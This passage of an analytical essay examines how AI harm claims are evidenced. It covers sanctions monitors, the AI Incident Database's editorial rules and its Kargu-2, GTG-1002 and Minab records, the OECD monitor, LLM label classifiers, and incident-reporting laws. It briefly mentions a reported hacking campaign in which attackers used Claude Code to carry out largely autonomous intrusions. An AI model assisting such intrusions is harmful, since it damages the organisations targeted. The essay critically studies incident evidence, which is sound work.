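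North Korea is right that MSMT is not a UN body. The team presented its 2025 report at a UN side event (UN Web TV, *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) 2nd Report Rollout Event*). In news coverage, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) attributed MSMT's work to the United Nations, which gives it an authority it does not have. But governments do not need a UN mandate to publish what they know, and the Security Council resolutions MSMT monitors remain in force.

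The charge of bias is more serious. MSMT consists of the United States and ten of its allies, so no Chinese or Russian expert can object to a draft. MSMT replies that it corroborates its findings and is filling the gap the panel left. Politics affected the old arrangement too. MSMT estimates that Russia was hosting 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean labourers at the end of 2025, so Russia had an interest in ending the scrutiny.

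The team has also published facts that embarrass its own members, such as that North Korean front companies were registered in the United States and that hackers used servers in the Netherlands. This makes fabrication less likely, but bias could still affect which cases the team investigates and how it interprets unclear evidence.

Impartiality matters less when outsiders can check the evidence. MSMT published cryptocurrency addresses, and Chinese, Russian and American analysts can all trace payments between them on a public ledger. Nobody outside the team can check the income estimate in the same way. The best evidence of AI involvement comes from companies and doesn't depend on MSMT, although most of those companies are American.

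Action by countries outside the team could provide a further check. Greig reports that Argentina opened an investigation into the woman MSMT had named and froze some assets, and that Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. The two governments evidently took the allegations seriously, but they may have been acting only on what MSMT had told them. The sanctions that Greig (2026) describes in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* are a weaker check, because the United States is a member of the team. A trial in Argentina or Pakistan would be a better test of the claims about payments and forged documents, since the defendants could see and answer the evidence. It would probably reveal little about AI, because people can launder money and forge passports without it.

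## The AI Incident Database: turning claims into records

People who want to know how often AI does harm usually search collections of incident records rather than sanctions reports or court files. One of the largest collections is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began work on in late 2018, inspired by the accident records that helped make flying safer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, with 4,743 news articles and other documents attached.

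The AI Incident Database's editors have no investigative powers and work from what others have published. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) makes this its governing principle. The database "records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and does not rule on every factual claim. An entry therefore shows that somebody made an allegation in public and that an editor thought it met the database's rules, not that the allegation is true.

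### Reports, incidents and issues

The guide, which took effect on 1 October 2026, defines a report as a source document with its own author, date and text. Any number of reports can support one incident record. A second article about the same event becomes another report, as does a later lawsuit or a regulator's notice.

This arrangement keeps copied stories from inflating the incident count. The 34 reports on the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, for example, belong to a single record. But the number of reports appears beside the title, and readers may mistake it for corroboration. Richards and colleagues found that this number depends mostly on how much effort a few prolific submitters make. One submitter told them he or she stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting, or when time ran out.

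Editors file a hazard as an "issue" if it has not yet led to a harmful event. PromptLock, the university's ransomware prototype, would be an issue because nobody had used it against a victim. The claim that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks would not qualify as an incident either, because it did not identify particular events.

### Five questions and a causal test

An editor has to answer five questions before creating an incident record:

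1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI system help cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

A near miss requires some outside intervention, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked.

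The second question is whether AI was involved, and the third is whether it contributed to the harm. Editors judge contribution by a but-for test, asking whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The Las Vegas explosion might well fail this test, since the attack probably did not depend on ChatGPT's answers.

Atherton and McGregor also write that a system is implicated if it played an important role, even if it was not the main cause. A case can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Suppose a fluent writer has a chatbot draft a fraudulent letter that he could easily have written himself. The chatbot played an important role, but the fraud would have happened anyway, so two careful editors could disagree about whether to include the case.

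In many cases nobody can answer the but-for question with confidence. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, acknowledge that the question concerns something that didn't happen, so the answer may be "unattainable". They add that the database's core method did not explicitly address such uncertainty. One optional classification scheme addresses it by marking technical details as "known" or "potential", but editors had applied the scheme to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

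For the fifth question, one source is enough if it clearly supports the date, the system, the mechanism and the harm. The editor checks what the source supports, which is easier than checking whether the source is right. A false article could therefore pass if it is detailed, while vague reporting would fail even when true.

### Choosing sources and words

The guide ranks sources for the first report in a new record. Public primary documents, such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, come first. Independent articles with clear sourcing come next, then local or specialist outlets with facts found nowhere else. A first-hand social media post is acceptable if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it.

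Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 belongs in the top group, although Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence for it. Atherton and McGregor anticipate this problem, warning that an institution's own documents may be authoritative about what it did but written to protect it on questions of responsibility. They also prefer the earliest free article among equally good ones, which is less wise because early reporters usually know least.

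Editors must also match their wording to the kind of source:

| Basis for the claim | Wording in the record |
|---|---|
| An allegation or pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company admits the event | The event as fact, with caution about disputed causes or harm |
| A court or regulator finds a violation | The finding as fact, naming the body where useful |
| A settlement without an admission | Still "alleged" |
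| A dispute over whether AI made something | The name of whoever decided that it did |

This is good legal practice, but readers can't tell from it how strong the evidence is. "Reportedly" can introduce one anonymous official's claim or a claim based on a recovered computer that several experts have examined.

The rules on AI detectors and attribution are sensible. Editors may not state as fact that AI made a recording if their only evidence is a detector's result. They may not treat an account's language, origin or political line as proof that a state controls it, or guess which company built an unnamed system.

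If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should revise the record, reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection. A notice on the page would be better than removal, which has the same drawback as MIT's unexplained withdrawal of its ransomware paper.

### Three records put to the test

Editors wrote the records on the Kargu-2, GTG-1002 and Minab before the October guide appeared, so any failings are partly those of older rules.

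The Kargu-2 record is titled "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". "Allegedly" applies to the hunting but not to "Autonomous", the most doubtful word in the title. "Remotely" probably comes from the UN panel's ambiguous phrase "remotely engaged", but in the title it suggests that somebody was flying an autonomous drone by remote control. The record's description omits the panel's "or", which left open whether the Kargu-2 had attacked anyone.

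The record cites weaker sources than it could. One copy of the AI Incident Database page lists four press articles and no UN document, although the panel's report is public. The page for STM, the drone's maker, shows only three reports. One of the four articles, from The New York Times, quotes experts who doubted that the panel had shown autonomous use, but the record's summary omits their doubts.

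The editors' summary of the hacking campaign, on the AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page, has a similar problem. Its title begins "Chinese State-Linked Operator (GTG-1002) Reportedly Uses Claude Code", so "reportedly" covers the use of Claude but not the link to China. The description is more careful and calls the group "purported". But it describes the AI extracting data "across roughly 30 targets" without mentioning that the attackers broke into only a handful. The record is dated 13 November 2025, the day Anthropic published its account, although Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. The new guide says to use the publication date only as a last resort.

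The doubts about GTG-1002 again appear in the attached reports. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. His doubt has not held up well. The article's other question, whether the attackers would have broken into more organisations by doing more of the work themselves, is still a good one, and it concerns AI contribution, which the record does not discuss separately.

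The Minab record, *Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database, is the most careful of the three. Its description states that Maven "was used in the campaign's targeting workflow", which separates AI's involvement in the campaign from its contribution to the strike on the school. The title is less successful because it describes a "Purportedly AI-Enabled" system as "Reportedly Implicated", and nobody seriously disputes that Maven uses AI. The uncertainty is about what Maven did for this target.

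One of the two attached articles, from The Guardian, is headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". The other, from The Washington Post, is probably the story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, which was based on more than a dozen anonymous sources. Albergotti's report blaming human analysts is not attached.

A box of machine-assigned labels appears below the editors' cautious text. One label gives "AI" as the entity that the sources present as the main cause. The record also lists Claude as an implicated system and Anthropic as a developer, so the strike appears among the incidents linked to Anthropic. A researcher who downloads these fields without the description will lose the distinction the editors made.

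### Comparison with UN panels and the Berkeley Protocol

The database asks for less evidence than sanctions panels or open-source investigators should collect, but its rules on correction are more explicit.

| | AI Incident Database | UN sanctions panels | Berkeley Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sources | One adequate source | No general number; the Libya panel wanted three kinds of evidence for explosive attacks on civilians | No fixed number |
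| Corroboration | Welcome but not required | Expected for anything the experts did not inspect | Checks of source, file and content against one another |
| Right of reply | A response after publication, if the accused sends one | A chance to answer, and publication of rebuttals, with exceptions | Left to the court or body using the evidence |
| Preservation | Web address and full text, but no required hash | Evidence in annexes, or in secure archives | Original file, page capture, hash and custody log |
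| Stated confidence | Words such as "reportedly" | Varies by panel | Depends on the body's standard of proof |
| Correction | Revision, reclassification or removal | Later reports can revise a finding | Investigators can repeat the cycle, leaving the original copy unedited |

In *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, the AI Incident Database says it would like to work with anyone listed in a record to provide their perspective. Those listed can also submit a response directly. These options are the closest thing it has to a right of reply. Editors do not have to contact the accused before publication or tell them afterwards that a record exists.

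Few companies have taken up the offer. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports tagged as responses, spread over 48 incidents, but 97 per cent of them did not meet the database's own definition, which required an official public statement from a developer or deployer. Many recorded what victims, lawmakers or other parties had done. The 2026 guide defines a response as any concrete action taken because of the incident, including one by a court or a victim. This matches what editors were already tagging, but makes the category less useful for finding out whether the accused has answered.

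Contacting companies would be manageable. The database had 962 incidents in March 2025, and the Minab strike of February 2026 is number 1492, which suggests roughly ten new records a week. Editors could send each named company the draft title and description, publish on schedule and add any reply later.

### How high the bar should be

The best argument for accepting a single source is that the accused often holds the other evidence. A rule requiring two independent sources would have excluded most of what AI companies report about their own users. It would also exclude victims who cannot prove what happened. Richards and colleagues describe a case in which students at a New Jersey high school reported that fake nude images of classmates were circulating. The police had recovered no images, but the case led to parents' meetings, school action and calls for new laws. Requiring a recovered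 image would have excluded this early warning.

The argument for requiring stronger evidence is that people cite the database's totals as fact, even though totals omit qualifiers such as "allegedly" that appear in individual records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, is proud that The Guardian relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale".

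In the earlier example of 100 claims, 20 of them true, a one-source rule would miss four true claims and admit 32 claims in total, overstating the number of true claims by 12. A rule requiring two independent sources would miss seven true claims and admit about 16 in total, understating the number by about four.

A database can avoid choosing between these errors by admitting claims based on one source, grading the evidence and letting researchers count only the records above a certain grade. Grades would give researchers a way to act on the guide's existing warning against treating the collection as a census or turning counts into safety rates.

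### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's incident monitor automates most of the editing. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and write the summary. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Its totals also need care, because its method page gives the average number of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

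At least four entries in the monitor cover the Minab strike:

| Entry | What it claims about AI |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2026 | Maven's recommendations "contributed to" the attack |
| 18 March 2026 | Claude reportedly "caused a fatal targeting error" |
| 14 April 2026 | Maven's recommendations led to casualties, including at a school |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude was "reportedly involved" |

The second entry, OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), contradicts itself. Its summary describes a strike that caused 165 to 180 deaths, but it is labelled an "AI hazard" on the grounds that no direct harm had occurred. The software had grouped six articles, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and labelled three as hazards, two as background and one as an incident. Under the OECD's method, an event takes the most common label among its articles, so the entry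 became a hazard.

The duplicates arise because the monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) appeared more than six weeks after the strike. The software writes each summary when it adds the event, so a later correction may produce a new entry while the old one remains unchanged.

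The latest of the four, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), counts as an incident "despite uncertainty about the exact use". Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor would have had to ask whether the children would probably have died without the AI. The OECD's definition also requires that AI directly or indirectly led to the harm, but in this case the software accepted reported involvement as enough.

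The OECD has also designed an incident report form that anyone could submit and that governments could use for voluntary or compulsory schemes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory. The framework includes a taxonomy of possible links between an AI system and an incident, which could help distinguish systems that were involved in an incident from those that contributed to it. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, people from the company that built or used the system can describe what the company did to stop or prevent the harm, which is useful information but does not answer an accusation.

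### Testing AI classifiers against people

Researchers at MIT use language models to sort the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of risk and severity. Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used trends from their tracker, so its errors could reach many readers. Their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents.

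The reviewers first worked separately and then agreed on a consensus label for each incident. The researchers measured agreement on severity and legal risk level with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights disagreements by the square of their size, so rating an incident 1 instead of 4 counts nine times as much as rating it 2 instead of 3.

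The two people scored only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale. They scored 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, but four of the eight models scored below zero there. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human score on all five classification schemes.

This is weaker support for automatic labelling than it seems, because the researchers refined the instructions on the same ten incidents they used to report the result. They acknowledge this and plan to test on new incidents. With only ten incidents, changing one label also shifts a simple agreement rate by ten percentage points.

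The comparison also favours the models. Suppose each reviewer picks the right label 80 per cent of the time, and their discussion always corrects the mistakes. Working separately, both would be right on only about 64 per cent of incidents. An equally accurate model would match the consensus on 80 per cent, so it would appear to be more accurate than the reviewers when it is not.

More importantly, the test could not show whether the labels were true, because reviewers had to rely on the attached reports and ignore anything else they knew. If every report wrongly blamed AI, the reviewers and the models would agree on the wrong label. Models did best on the causal scheme, which includes the "AI" label on the Minab record, but good agreement in this test is no reason to trust that label.

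### What companies must report by law

A law can make companies hand over evidence they would not volunteer. McGregor thinks companies have the best information about AI failures but avoid writing it down because a plaintiff could use a detailed account of harm against them in court.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring and policing. A provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, once it establishes a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or ten if somebody died. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This would help with the problem of models that change before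 anyone has examined them.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Many of these incidents involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The published facts about GTG-1002 fall far short of that threshold.

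SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also contains two tests that resemble those for AI contribution. It excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and OpenAI defended itself on this ground after the Las Vegas explosion. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Neither law would make much information public, because companies report to the authorities and California exempts the reports from public-records requests. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and citizens' reports, with an independent body to receive them. An investigative board could then examine the most significant cases, much as air accident investigators do in aviation. Its findings would be far better material for a database than news articles.

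Military cases would probably still be missing. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. A European army whose targeting software selected a school as a target would therefore have no duty to report it under Article 73. The Act did not apply to the American strike on Minab in any case. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. To learn about AI in war, the public will still have to rely on journalists, UN investigators and the databases that collect their work.

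### A model record for the Kargu-2

Airwars already grades its records of civilian harm. It rated the evidence in a Libyan case from February 2020 "Fair", which means that two or more credible sources reported the harm and that a belligerent was probably or certainly active nearby. Other entries in its *Civilian Casualties* are "Contested" because sources make competing claims about who was responsible. Airwars gives the status of the strike separately, so a reader can see that an attack probably happened even if the harm is less certain.

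The same approach would suit AI incidents, with a grade for each part of the claim. Four grades are enough for the Kargu-2:

- Established: physical evidence or two independent sources support the claim.
- Supported: one credible source gives a specific basis for it.
- Asserted: a source states it without publishing the basis.
- No evidence: no source offers evidence for it.

An editor can add "disputed" if somebody in a position to know denies the claim. The record might then read:

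| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | UN Panel Reported Possible Autonomous Attacks by Kargu-2 Drones in Libya |
| Type | Issue, until evidence of a specific attack appears |
| Date | March 2021, the first public report; the alleged attacks came after 27 March 2020 |
| Description | Forces of Libya's UN-recognised government reportedly used drones, possibly including Turkish-made Kargu-2s, against retreating fighters in 2020. A UN panel wrote that autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", but published no evidence that one had chosen its own target. A Turkish official denied it. The panel identified nobody harmed by a Kargu-2. |
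| Main source | The UN panel's final report |
| Sources on the doubts | The New York Times, UNIDIR, the Turkish denials |

| Part of the claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Kargu-2 was in Libya | Established | Remnants of the drone, and the panel's table of embargo breaches |
| Event: Kargu-2s attacked retreating fighters | Asserted | The panel's wording allows for other drones and gives no date or place |
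| AI involvement: software chose a target | Asserted, disputed | "Programmed to" may describe only what the drone could do |
| AI contribution: the harm depended on the software | No evidence | Howitzers and missiles were hitting the same forces |
| Attribution: Turkey supplied the drones | Supported | The panel named Turkey for a specific transfer |
| Attribution: the Tripoli government's forces used them | Asserted | Confidential sources for the account as a whole |
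| Extent: the drones killed soldiers | No evidence | The panel's "casualties" were among air-defence systems, and it did not link any to a Kargu-2 |

Despite its fame, the case is classified as an issue because the five questions require a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it and some identifiable harm, and the published evidence shows none of these. Keeping the record as an issue is better than deleting it, since people who have read the headlines can still look up what they were based on.

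The separate grades also make the record easier to correct. If someone published a flight log showing that a Kargu-2 had lost its data link before choosing a target, an editor could raise the grade for AI involvement without changing the grade for deaths. Until then, a researcher could count the case as a breach of the arms embargo but not as an autonomous killing.
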